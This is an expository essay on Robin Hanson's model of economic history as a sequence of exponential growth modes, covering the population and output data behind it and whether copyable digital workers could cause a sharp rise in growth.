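# Economic growth as a sequence of growth modes, and whether digital workers would cause a sharp break

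## Doubling times, growth modes and digital workers

The growth-mode view of economic history divides the human past into a few very long periods. Output grew at a roughly constant rate within each period, and each rate was far higher than the one before. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) built the first formal model of this view in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, and called the periods growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. The economy has changed mode before and might do so again, and Hanson proposes machines that can do a person's job as a possible cause.

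In *Economics Of The Singularity*, written for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson says that about 10,000 proto-humans were alive some two million years ago, and that about four million humans lived by hunting and gathering by ten thousand years ago. That 400-fold rise is between eight and nine doublings, so each doubling took nearly a quarter of a million years. Farmers then doubled their numbers about every 900 years, and since the Industrial Revolution the value of world output has doubled about every 15 years. On these figures, farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. Another speedup in that range would shorten the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months.

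### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy's growth rate is the proportion by which its output rises in a year. If the rate stays at g, output after t years is e^(gt) times what it was. The doubling time T satisfies e^(gT) = 2, so T = ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g.

The International Monetary Fund forecasts that the world economy will grow by 3.1% in 2026 (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). Dividing 0.693 by 0.031 gives 22.4, so at that rate output doubles in a little over 22 years. By the same formula, a doubling time of 15 years means growth of 4.6% a year, 900 years means a little under 0.08%, and a quarter of a million years means about 0.0003%. The world economy is now growing more slowly than Hanson's industrial figure, which is based on twentieth-century data. The most recent full doubling took about 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, according to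 Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

The formula assumes that growth compounds continuously, whereas newspapers report the rise over a whole year. This makes little difference at 3% growth but matters at high rates. An economy whose output rises by 30% over a year, the usual threshold for "explosive growth", doubles in 2.6 years, while the formula gives 2.3.

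Growth is exponential when its rate is constant, so every doubling takes the same time. It is superexponential when the rate rises. Roodman uses one equation for both cases: dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), where y is output, t is time and s is a constant. The growth rate is then s·y^B. If B is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on the size of the economy, and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, and growth is superexponential. The table uses B = 1 for the superexponential path, which makes the growth rate proportional to output. Both paths double in the first 20 years.

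| Year | Exponential: output | Exponential: growth rate | Superexponential: output | Superexponential: growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.5% | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.5% | 1.3 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 3.5% | 2.0 | 5% |
| 30 | 2.8 | 3.5% | 4.0 | 10% |
| 35 | 3.4 | 3.5% | 8.0 | 20% |
| 39 | 3.9 | 3.5% | 40 | 100% |
| 40 | 4.0 | 3.5% | infinite | infinite |

On the superexponential path, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 20 years, then 10, then 5, and so on. Infinitely many of these intervals add up to only 40 years, so output becomes infinite at year 40. This is called hyperbolic growth. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the equation must fail before then, but it doesn't indicate when. Roodman describes another superexponential model, by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which output can accelerate forever without reaching infinity.

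In year 10 the two paths differ by about 6%, which is much less than the uncertainty in any estimate of ancient output. The paths would be hard to tell apart using poor data that covered only one doubling.

In a sequence of growth modes, growth is exponential within each mode but superexponential over the whole sequence, because each mode grows faster than the last. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky takes it as undisputed that the last two centuries brought by far the fastest growth. He says this could be either the latest part of one continuous acceleration or the arrival of a new mode. He leans towards acceleration, but calls the fit ambiguous and allows that perfect data might reveal a mixture of the two.

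### World product, and why a head count can stand in for it

World product, also called gross world product, is the value at market prices of everything the world produces in a year. It equals average income per person times population. For 2026 the total is about $128 trillion at market exchange rates, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses IMF forecasts. That is about $20 trillion, or nearly a fifth, more than in 2023, but much of the rise is inflation. The growth rates economists compare across centuries exclude price changes.

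Nobody kept such accounts before modern times, and for most of the past the only usable quantity is population. The argument for using it goes back to Thomas Malthus. Suppose farmers adopt a better plough. Harvests rise, families eat better, and more of their children survive. The larger population then shares the same land, so each additional worker adds less food than the last, and income per person falls until births and deaths balance again. In such an economy, called Malthusian, the extra people absorb the extra output and income stays near subsistence. DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, the notes for a graduate course in economic history, describes the farming age from 5000 BC to AD 1500 this way, with better technology increasing the population without raising living standards.

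If income per person always returns to the same level, output rises in proportion to population, so population can serve as an index of output. Hanson therefore expresses ancient world product as a number of people living at subsistence. The underlying series, from DeLong, includes a small adjustment that ties income per person to the rate of population growth.

Scholars dispute how far the Malthusian account holds. In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, Gregory Clark argues that the average person in the farming societies of 1800 lived no better than remote foraging ancestors, and perhaps worse. Clark also reports a contrary estimate by Angus Maddison, an economic historian whose figures many others use, that income per person in western Europe rose from $450 in AD 1 to $1,232 in 1820, in 1990 dollars. Maddison's figures imply a rise of about 0.055% a year, which population figures alone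 would not show and which is not trivial compared with the 0.08% at which Hanson's farming economy grew. Yet even if the whole world had matched Maddison's western Europe throughout the farming era, growth would have been around 0.13% a year, against 4.6% under industry. The gap between the modes would narrow, but growth under industry would still be about 35 times as fast.

After about 1800, population no longer works as a proxy for world product, because wealth began to grow faster than population. From then on, a world product series has to use direct estimates of output.

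### Labour, capital and technology

A production function is a formula that relates an economy's output (Y) to what it uses to produce it. The simplest versions have three variables. Labour (L) is the work people do. Capital (K) is the stock of machines, buildings and other durable things that people have made to produce more. Technology (A) is knowledge of how to combine the two. A common form, called Cobb-Douglas, is Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a), where a is capital's share of income.

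According to Hanson in IEEE Spectrum, wages are about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a is about one-third. Doubling capital while the workforce stays the same therefore raises output by only 26%. Doubling the workforce alone raises it by 59%, and doubling both doubles it. A society can add capital as fast as it is willing to save and invest, but each addition raises output less if the workforce does not keep up, and the workforce can grow only as fast as people reproduce. In a farming economy land is also an input, and its fixed supply brings income back down in the Malthusian story.

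Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. Machines have been both to human workers, sometimes within a single industry. Hanson gives the example of mass-produced cars in the 1920s, which machines largely assembled. Cheap cars raised the pay of machinists and designers, because a good design was now worth more, but cut the pay of saddle makers and stable hands. Hanson argues that machines have so far complemented people much more than they have replaced them. This has been good for wages, but it has also left the economy dependent on a supply of people that nobody can increase quickly.

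### Workers that a factory can make

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer simulation of a particular human brain, accurate enough to do that person's work. To make one, technicians would scan a brain finely enough to record the type and position of every part of every neuron. They would then combine the scan with models of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the result on a computer. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain. "Digital worker" is the broader term for any software, emulation or AI system, that can do a job in place of a person and that its owner can copy.

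Hanson (2004), in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, expected emulations to come first because AI had progressed slowly for decades and might need centuries more to do almost everything people do. AI has since progressed much faster. But the economic argument requires only that the worker be capable, cheap and copyable, so it applies in much the same way to both technologies.

A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate, and more investment can't shorten a childhood. When Roodman wrote, world population was growing by about 1% a year, a rate at which it doubles in roughly 70 years. A second copy of a trained program needs only a computer to run on. Hanson guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Labour would then behave like capital in the production function, because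 the economy could spend part of its output on more workers, who would produce more output to pay for still more workers, without a twenty-year wait in each round.

It is harder to say how much faster the economy would grow, and Hanson has given rather different answers. In IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that the ability to make workers quickly could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate, and that cheaper computing and faster innovation would have to supply the rest of the increase. In the simple growth models of his 2004 essay, this ability alone can cut the doubling time to a month, a week or less, which means growth hundreds of times faster than today's. The gap depends on what a model assumes about the cost of new machines and the work they cannot do, which the verbal argument does not settle.

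### Three meanings of "discontinuous"

People who argue over whether digital workers would cause a discontinuity often mean different things by the word. One meaning is a jump in the level of output, as if the world produced 100 units one month and 200 the next with nothing in between. Neither a sequence of growth modes nor a continuous acceleration implies such a jump, because output changes smoothly in both.

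A sharp break can also mean a fast change in the growth rate. Hanson (2004) illustrates this with an imaginary transition about as gradual as the one to industry. World growth is 6% in 2039 and 2040, with the usual variation of half a point, and in 2041 it rises by no more than that. It then rises to 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. Output never jumps overnight, but these five rates compound to make the economy nearly 28 times as large at the end of 2046 as it was at the start of 2042.

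"Sharp" can also mean fast relative to the old doubling time. The Industrial Revolution took a few centuries, which was quick for an economy that had been doubling every 900 years. The change to farming took a few millennia, which was even quicker relative to the earlier doubling time of nearly a quarter of a million years. The doubling time is now about 22 years, so a rise in growth from 3% to 30% over four decades would not be sharp in this sense, though it would change the world enormously.

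The two questions are therefore whether digital workers would move the world economy to a much higher growth rate, and whether the rate would change abruptly, both in calendar years and relative to the present doubling time. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, asks whether growth over the next few centuries will stay steady, increase radically or fall back towards zero. Writers who accept the same three eras differ on what a fourth would look like. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* extends the pattern to sustained double-digit growth, with a doubling time measured in years. Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, expects a switch, completed within five years, to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

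Hanson had argued elsewhere that a single invention was unlikely to push the world economy quickly into very fast growth, because the economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer. Hal Finney, who reposted Hanson's 2004 essay to a mailing list, asked why emulations, which are also a computer technology, would be an exception.

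## Hanson's model: history as a combination of exponentials

Hanson built his growth-mode model by assuming that a few exponentials lay behind estimates of world product over two million years, then finding the levels and growth rates that best reproduced those estimates. He tried both adding the exponentials and combining them with a CES formula, in which one mode can crowd out or reinforce another. The two methods fit about equally well but give quite different pictures of the industrial economy. In the sum, industry doubles every 15 years and has been the largest term since 1903. In the CES fit, it doubles every 6.3 years and became the larger part of the economy only in 2020.

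Hanson revised the paper several times between 1998 and October 2000. The figures below come from the 3 May 2000 version unless marked with another date.

### The data

De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, built the series that Hanson started from by multiplying estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. The income figures from 1820 onward are Maddison's. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when income was higher. Each additional percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. De Long assumed that the same relation held before 1820 and used it to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. This gives $92 per person in 1,000,000 BC and only $138 in AD 1500.

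De Long also made a much larger adjustment, for new goods. He estimated that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on things that did not exist in 1800, and so, "somewhat arbitrarily", added a further fourfold rise in output per person since then. This raises measured growth in the industrial mode. World product rises 37-fold between 1900 and 2000 with the adjustment and a little under 19-fold without it, and the average doubling time from 1950 to 2000 is 15 years rather than nearly 18. Finney (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a set of comments on the March 2000 draft, was alarmed to learn of the fourfold factor and wondered how meaningful any estimate of world product over millennia could be.

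For dates before 10,000 BC, De Long had used three population figures that Edward Deevey published in 1960. Hanson regarded these as old speculation and replaced them with two newer estimates. The anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues had concluded from genetic evidence that about 10,000 people were alive around two million BC. The other estimate, about half a million people, comes from Weiss (1984), *On the Number of Members of the Genus Homo*, an attempt to work out how many humans have ever lived. Hawks and colleagues accepted it for the period between a million and half a million BC, and Hanson assigned it to 750,000 BC.

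The finished series has 54 points, unevenly spread. Only two fall before 10,000 BC, though that is more than 99% of the period, while De Long's table has 16 dates between 1900 and 2000. The hunting mode therefore rests on those two prehistoric estimates and a figure of about four million people in 10,000 BC. Constant growth from the first of these three figures to the last would give a population of about 430,000 in 750,000 BC, so the estimate of half a million for that date is close to an exponential path. Even so, the evidence for steady growth is weak. According to Swanbrow (2000), in *Study puts 'Eve theory' of human evolution to rest*, Hawks and colleagues found only that the genetic data did not disprove it. Hanson later called the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" in Overcoming Bias, and treated a smooth forager era as a prediction of his hypothesis.

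### A sum of four exponentials

Hanson's first model has the form

Y = A₁e^(g₁t) + A₂e^(g₂t) + A₃e^(g₃t) + A₄e^(g₄t)

where Y is world product, t is time, and each term has its own level A and growth rate g. All four terms are present throughout. The slow ones start out large and the fast ones minute, and a faster term sooner or later overtakes a slower one. Hanson chose the eight numbers that made the squared errors in the logarithm of world product as small as possible. In logarithms, a miss by a factor of two counts the same in 5000 BC as in 1950. Without them, the enormous output of recent decades would decide everything.

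| Term | Doubling time | Largest term from | Speed relative to the term before | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | start of the data | – | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 267 times | 7.5 |
| (unnamed) | 58 years | 1730 | 15 times | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 times | over 6.3 |

For the last column, Hanson compared world product at the end of a term's period with what the earlier terms alone would have produced by then.

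Hanson gives the average error as 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve. The 1.8% presumably refers to the logarithmic scale on which he did the fitting, since it is too small to be the typical gap between actual and fitted output. De Long's series falls by 19% between 1100 and 1300, whereas a sum of growing exponentials can only rise, so the curve must miss at least one of those two dates by far more than 1.8%. The figure is useful for comparing models, but it does not mean that Hanson's model reproduces ancient output to within 2%.

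Hanson attributes most of the error to fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which the model leaves out. For example, De Long's series rises by only 8% between 200 BC and AD 400, when a doubling time of 860 years would have produced a rise of 62%.

Three of the terms have an obvious historical counterpart, but the 58-year term does not, even though it is the largest from 1730 to 1903. Hanson thought that this term, which grows at an intermediate speed, was there only to let the model describe a slower transition, and he found that leaving it out made the fit visibly much worse. Without it, the sum would change speed too quickly, because its growth rate is the average of its terms' growth rates, weighted by their size. Had the 15-year term overtaken the farming term directly, its share of the total would have gone from 10% to 90% in about 97 years. Growth rises much more slowly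 in De Long's series, from an average of 0.5% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century to 4.6% in the second half of the twentieth.

### Joining the modes with a CES formula

Instead of adding a term that corresponds to nothing in particular, one can let the speed of each transition vary. Hanson did this by combining two modes, of sizes x and y, as

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, C is the sum of x and y. When a is between 0 and 1, C is larger than the sum and the modes are complements; when a is above 1, C is smaller than the sum and they are substitutes. As a becomes very large, C approaches the larger of x and y, so the economy switches modes when the new one overtakes the old.

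Hanson nested the formula, first combining the hunting and farming terms, then combining the result with the industry term. He estimated a separate value of *a* for each step. The model has eight free parameters (three levels, three growth rates and two values of *a*), as many as the four-term sum.

| Mode | Doubling time | Larger part from | Speed relative to the mode before | Doublings of world product | a |
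|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | start of the data | – | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

The average error is 1.7%, and the total squared error is 8.5% smaller than for the sum. This improvement is too small to give much reason to choose between the models on the data alone. Hanson prefers the CES version, in which every mode has a recognisable name.

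Hanson's claim that each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as its predecessor holds for the CES fit but not for the sum. In the sum, the 15-year industrial term grows only 57 times as fast as the farming term, and the acceleration comes in two steps. The speedup of about 60 in Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article reflects the 15-year figure. No earlier economy existed to compare with hunting, so Hanson used the growth of animal brains. He calculated from fossil evidence that the largest brain size had doubled about every 34 million years since animals became common in the fossil record, roughly 550 million years ago. The population of human hunters grew about 150 times as fast. He grants that brain growth isn't obviously growth in world product, and he did not use it in the fitting.

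### How long a transition lasts

The effect of a on the length of a transition follows from the formula. Let x grow at the rate g and y at the higher rate h. Taking logarithms gives ln C = (1/a)·ln(x^a + y^a), and differentiating this with respect to time gives

growth rate of C = (x^a·g + y^a·h) / (x^a + y^a)

The combined growth rate is therefore a weighted average of g and h, with weights proportional to x^a and y^a. The ratio of the new mode's weight to the old mode's is (y/x)^a, which grows at the rate a(h − g). For the new mode's weight to go from 10% to 90%, this ratio has to rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. The time required is

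ln 81 / (a(h − g)), or about 4.39 / (a(h − g)).

The farming mode grew at 0.076% a year, and the hunting mode grew negligibly by comparison. With a = 2.4, the transition to farming takes about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90% complete, from roughly 6060 BC to 3650 BC. The industrial mode grows at 11% a year, and with a = 0.094 the same stretch of the transition to industry takes about 430 years, from around 1806 to 2234. If the modes had simply added together, the transition to farming would have taken 5,800 years and the transition to industry only 40. The fitted values of a therefore make the transition to farming 2.4 times as fast as simple addition would, and make the transition to industry take nearly 11 times as long.

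The value for farming depends on very few observations. De Long's table has only two dates inside the transition, 5000 BC and 4000 BC, and he mentions one authority who put the population around 5000 BC at about eight times the usual estimate. There is far more data for the industrial transition. The table below compares average annual growth in De Long's series with the growth implied by Hanson's CES parameters.

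| Period | De Long's series | CES fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1750 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 1750–1800 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 1800–1850 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 1850–1900 | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| 1900–1950 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1950–2000 | 4.6% | 4.3% |

The fairly close agreement shows how a mode with a doubling time of 6.3 years can fit a century in which output never doubled nearly that fast. Finney had doubted that industry could sustain such a rate. Hanson (2000) replied, under the same title, that the growth rate in the middle of a transition is only half of its final value. On this account, the late twentieth-century economy, with its 15-year doubling time, was less than halfway between farming and full industrial growth.

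As a falls towards 0, x^a and y^a both approach 1, so the weights on g and h become equal and the combined growth rate approaches their average. C itself increases without limit, because it contains a factor that approaches 2^(1/a). Hanson writes instead that when a = 0 the combination becomes x times y, so that the two growth rates add, which does not follow from the formula. He is right that the transition becomes infinitely slow in this limit, and the error does not affect his results because neither fitted value of a is zero.

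The formula also works better as a flexible way of joining two growth curves than as an account of how an economy turns inputs into output. The elasticity of substitution that gives the CES form its name equals 1/(1 − a). It is about 1.1 for the industrial transition, which is an ordinary value, but −0.7 for the farming transition, and standard production theory does not allow a negative elasticity.

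### What changed from draft to draft

The idea came before the CES version. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list announcement from June 1998, Hanson (1998) gave the current mode a doubling time of 15 years and said it had lasted about a century. He announced a revision on 22 March 2000 in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000), and the revision's tables survive in Finney's comments. Hanson had not yet replaced Deevey's prehistoric figures, so comparing the March results with the later ones shows how much the replacement matters.

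The description of hunting as one steady mode depends on which estimates for the Pleistocene are used, but the farming and industrial parameters do not. The sum in the March draft had five terms because the period before farming needed two, with doubling times of 515,000 and about 130,000 years. (The table prints the second as 13K, but its other columns fit only 130K.) The CES fit also needed an additional early term. With the newer estimates, a single hunting mode was enough. The later modes barely changed. The March sum already had terms with doubling times of 860, 58 and 15 years, and the March CES fit already had doubling times of 908 and 6.3 years, the same two values of a, and 2019 as the year in which industry overtook the rest.

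In a further message to the list on 12 April, Hanson (2000) announced the change of data and the comparison to animal brains. In a later version, he kept the choice between four added exponentials and three CES modes, and wrote in the abstract that each mode raised world product by a factor of a few hundred. This matches the May figures of 8.9 and 7.6 doublings, which are 480-fold and 190-fold rises. The changes in wording mostly concern the forecast. Hanson now measured a possible next doubling time in days instead of weeks, but was more cautious about whether the change would come. In May he had written that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. In the later text, which Karnofsky quotes in Cold Takes, he wrote that it "could see" one.

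### What the modes might be

Hanson observes that some part of the economy is nearly always growing much faster than the whole. Its growth usually slows when it is limited by the size of the rest of the economy. Very rarely, it changes the economy so thoroughly that total growth speeds up to match it. On this view, a mode begins as a small, fast-growing sector inside an older economy and keeps its own pace as it takes over. This view also implies that only a handful of the thousands of large changes in economic history were fundamental, and that the others either made little difference or were bound to happen at roughly the same scale and time.

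Farming fits this description well. Populations that lived on domesticated plants and animals seem to have grown exponentially for several millennia before they outweighed the hunters. Farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, so it makes sense that farming replaced hunting and that the fitted a is above 1. Industry, by contrast, drew on workers released by better farming, and industrial techniques in turn improved farming. Hanson sees this as a reason why the modes complemented each other and the change was gradual.

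The date of 2020 is hard to reconcile with such a literal reading. Finney asked whether agriculture really still produced more than industry, when farmers were a tiny part of the American population. In the May version, Hanson accepted that the labels could not be taken literally and that much of the economy outside farming would have to count as part of the "old" mode.

The formula suggests a simpler answer, because when x and y are equal, C is 2^(1/a) times as large as either. That factor is 2 for a plain sum and about 1,600 for a = 0.094. Almost all of world product at the crossover therefore comes from combining the two terms rather than from their separate sizes, and neither term measures the output of an identifiable sector. The 2020 crossover marks only when the model's growth rate is halfway between the farming rate and the industrial rate.

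To find what, other than farms and factories, separates the old mode from the new, Hanson looked for activities that were already growing at the new rate before the economy as a whole was. Science was a candidate. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price reported in 1963 that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product was taking about a century to double. Hanson took this as a weak hint that the industrial mode rests on networks of specialists who exchange written knowledge, whereas the farming mode had depended on seeds and artefacts spreading from place to place.

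The match is weaker than it looks because Price's measures grew at different speeds. Important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. With such varied measures to choose from, one was likely to have a doubling time close to 15 years. None has a doubling time close to the 6.3 years of the CES fit. To match that figure, Hanson has to suppose that some very broad measure of scientific activity grew faster still.

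The equations do not explain why the economy had not grown faster earlier if it was capable of doing so. Roodman observes that a sum of exponentials implies that the dynamics behind every later revolution were already present in the ape-like ancestors of two million years ago, and took different lengths of time to become large enough to notice. Taken literally, this is absurd, because the 15-year term, traced backwards, falls below the subsistence output of a single person by the early fifteenth century and shrinks towards zero before that. Roodman adds that one could derive a sum of exponentials from a system of linear equations in which several quantities feed one another's growth, but that Hanson does not make this argument.

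Hanson proposes that a mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a minimum size, density or level of technology. In a variant, new modes are found by chance, and a larger economy makes more attempts, so a discovery becomes likely at around a certain scale. Hanson sees some support for this in a graph of growth rates against world product, which looks roughly like a staircase, with each step marking the scale at which a faster mode became possible. The proposal is more plausible than the idea that an industrial sector has existed since the Pleistocene, but it is an addition to the fitted model, in which the fast terms have no threshold and no beginning.

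### Forecasting the twentieth century from 1900

To test the models' robustness, Hanson refitted both using only the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the next hundred years with what happened. World product in De Long's series rose 37-fold, while the four-term sum had forecast a 35-fold rise and the CES model a 22-fold rise. The CES model got the timing wrong, putting the year in which industry would overtake the rest at about 2060 instead of 2020, but its estimate of the industrial doubling time was 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 years from the full data. Hanson concluded that the model's growth rates were more reliable than its dates.

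Both forecasts were better than a simple extrapolation. De Long's series grew by about 2.7% a year between 1875 and 1900, and a century at that rate would have brought only a 14-fold rise. The models correctly implied that growth would keep accelerating. But Hanson chose the formulas and the number of terms with the whole twentieth century in view, so this was not a full forecast. The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on De Long's allowance for new goods, without which the actual rise was 19-fold. That lower figure doesn't show that the CES model was more accurate, because removing the allowance would also change the data before 1900, and therefore both forecasts.

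The years since 2000 are a stricter test, because Hanson could not have fitted the models to them. His CES parameters imply that world product would rise 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, or an average of 5.2% a year. A constant doubling time of 15 years, as in the sum, gives a 2.4-fold rise, or 4.6% a year. Roodman reports that world product only doubled in those years, which is about 3.6% a year. New goods may account for part of the shortfall. De Long's allowance for them added about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth between 1950 and 2000, and the same addition after 2000 would bring growth to about 4.3%. That is close to the sum's 4.6% but well below the CES fit, in which growth should by now have passed 5% and still be rising towards 11%.

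## How well the farming and industrial transitions are documented

Hanson fitted his farming mode to De Long's series, and most of De Long's population figures for the farming era go back to a popular historical atlas published in 1978. Its two compilers admitted that they had guessed many of the early numbers. Other evidence supports a rise in population growth when people took up farming, and a much larger rise in economic growth around the Industrial Revolution. The pattern of growth in the millennia between the two is far less certain.

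### From head counts to output

For dates before 1820, De Long inferred income per person from the rate of population growth. Without his allowance for new goods, a constant population implies about $340 a person, and each tenth of a percentage point of annual population growth adds about $117. The series therefore uses population twice, first as a head count and then, through its growth rate, to estimate income per person. Before 1820, the world series uses no separate evidence from harvests, wages or trade.

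Errors in the population figures therefore cause errors in income. If the figures overstate a century's population growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, income comes out about $58, or roughly a sixth, too high. Such errors matter less over long periods. De Long also published a version in which income per person stays flat until 1500. Between 10,000 BC and AD 1500, world product rises 106-fold (0.041% a year) in that version and 159-fold (0.044% a year) in the one he preferred. Population accounts for nearly all of the growth in both versions.

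De Long said he could have used almost any authority's population figures because nearly all of them agree, but he warned that this agreement did not make them correct. When he reprinted the essay in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), he wrote that it was time to update the essay.

### One atlas behind many tables

De Long took his population column from the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer (1993) used United Nations figures from 1920 onward, Deevey's figures for dates before 10,000 BC, and McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) for everything between. Colin McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers.

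The record of growth in the farming era starts from McEvedy and Jones's estimate of four million people in 10,000 BC. They supposed that the early human species *Homo erectus* could have lived in about a quarter of the 68 million square kilometres of the Old World south of latitude 50° north, excluding Australia. Gorillas live at about one per square kilometre, but land supports far fewer meat-eaters than plant-eaters, so McEvedy and Jones assumed one human for every ten square kilometres and arrived at 1.7 million. Later humans roughly doubled their range by moving into the far north, the Americas and Australia, which brought the total close to four million. As a check, McEvedy and Jones pointed to similar densities among Aboriginal Australians. They thought such reasoning usually gave an answer "fairly certain within an order of magnitude".

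BioNumbers' *Human Population Size at onset of Neolithic 10000 years before present* gives six million for about the same date. It also describes how researchers produced a growth curve for all of earlier human history by drawing an exponential from 10,000 people two million years ago to those six million. A curve drawn this way cannot show whether the number of foragers grew steadily.

The next nine thousand years are no better documented. Garfinkel found in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to derive from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. A page about the atlas by the Swiss university EPFL probably summarises this paragraph. In that summary, world population rose by half in the fifth millennium BC and then doubled every millennium until it reached 50 million in 1000 BC. Kremer's figures for every thousand years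 from 5000 to 1000 BC are 5, 7, 14, 27 and 50 million, which follow the same rule with some rounding. Hanson had to use these numbers in his model to date the transition to farming and estimate its speed.

The later figures also have problems. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examines the atlas country by country. McEvedy and Jones wrote that there was "really nothing" on which to base a calculation for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, yet they gave totals for it. They assigned the same growth between AD 1 and 1000 to 35% of countries. They also tended to estimate a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had, so using their population figures to measure the economy is partly circular.

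A second problem of circularity affects the evidence for growth modes. McEvedy and Jones defended their world population total for AD 1 by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they believed everyone accepted. Kremer worried that whoever made the estimates might have had a growth model in mind, but he reasoned that exponential interpolation would count against his own theory, in which growth accelerates. Such interpolation would favour Hanson's theory, so the good fit of a constant farming growth rate is weaker evidence than it appears, because the compilers adjusted at least one important figure towards an exponential curve.

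Deevey's prehistoric estimates, which Hanson dropped, lean instead toward accelerating growth. Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, points out that Deevey assumed humans spread over an ever larger area for a million years and lived ever more densely within it. Together, these assumptions produce accelerating growth regardless of how the population actually grew. Deevey later called this work "not very professional".

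Other tables offer little independent confirmation. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (Newberry 2023) compared six tables and found that HYDE, a widely used database, is nearly identical to the atlas before the mid-twentieth century. McEvedy and Jones had relied heavily on work from decades earlier. Maddison used their figures to fill gaps for years after 1500 and used them extensively for earlier years. But according to Guinnane, he changed 23% of their country figures for the year 1000 and 40% for 1500. For example, he doubled the population of Peru in 1000 and more than doubled that of the future United States in 1500.

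### How much a 1.5-fold error matters

If one population figure is wrong by a factor f, the growth rate measured over a neighbouring interval of T years is wrong by ln f / T. A 1.5-fold error (ln f = 0.405) changes the annual rate by only 0.004 percentage points over 10,000 years, but by 0.027 points over 1,500 years. The second error is large relative to growth in the farming era, which was well under 0.1% a year.

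The table applies this to the population of AD 1. It changes only that figure and keeps Kremer's four million for 10,000 BC and 425 million for 1500.

| Population in AD 1 | Annual growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Annual growth, AD 1 to 1500 | Second rate relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% | 2.6 times |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% | 1.6 times |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% | 0.8 times |

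Kremer's estimate of the population in AD 1 implies that growth sped up within the farming era. If the true population was 1.5 times as large, growth slowed down, and if it was two-thirds as large, growth sped up much more. The growth rates before and after AD 1 would be equal if the population was about 231 million, only 36% above Kremer's estimate. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, wrote in a reply to Garfinkel that the real error could easily exceed a factor of 1.5. He favours the view that growth has accelerated continuously, but he accepted that the estimates for AD 1 could not support it.

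Estimates for the Americas suggest that errors of this size are realistic. Guinnane reports that early twentieth-century scholars put the population of North America north of Mexico before European contact at anywhere from 1.2 million to 18 million, and that later work narrowed the range only to 1.2–6.1 million. Those figures are for a date about 1,500 years after AD 1. Errors in different regions may partly cancel in a world total, but not if the compilers made the same assumptions about growth.

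### What archaeology adds about farming

Radiocarbon dates can give evidence about early populations that does not come from the atlas. Archaeologists date charcoal, seeds and bones from sites across a region and count how many of the dates fall in each century, assuming that more people leave more remains. Garfinkel examined several such datasets. They tend to show bursts of growth in different millennia in different regions, rather than one worldwide change. The researchers who compiled the datasets usually attribute a burst to the start of intensive farming in that region. Christiano judged the data consistent with an average doubling time of roughly 2,000 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, close to the 1,850 years that Kremer's figures imply.

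McEvedy and Jones also saw farming as a series of regional changes. They put Europe's population at about a quarter of a million before farming arrived in the fifth millennium BC, and at more than two million by 3000 BC. At that rate, the population doubled three times in roughly 2,000 years, or once every 670 years. Kremer's world total took about twice as long to double over the same period. These figures are also guesses, but they illustrate how a world series can hide faster local changes. If every region switched quickly but at its own date, the world growth rate would still have risen slowly. The 2,400-year transition in Hanson's fit may mostly reflect how long farming took to start in, or spread to, enough of the world.

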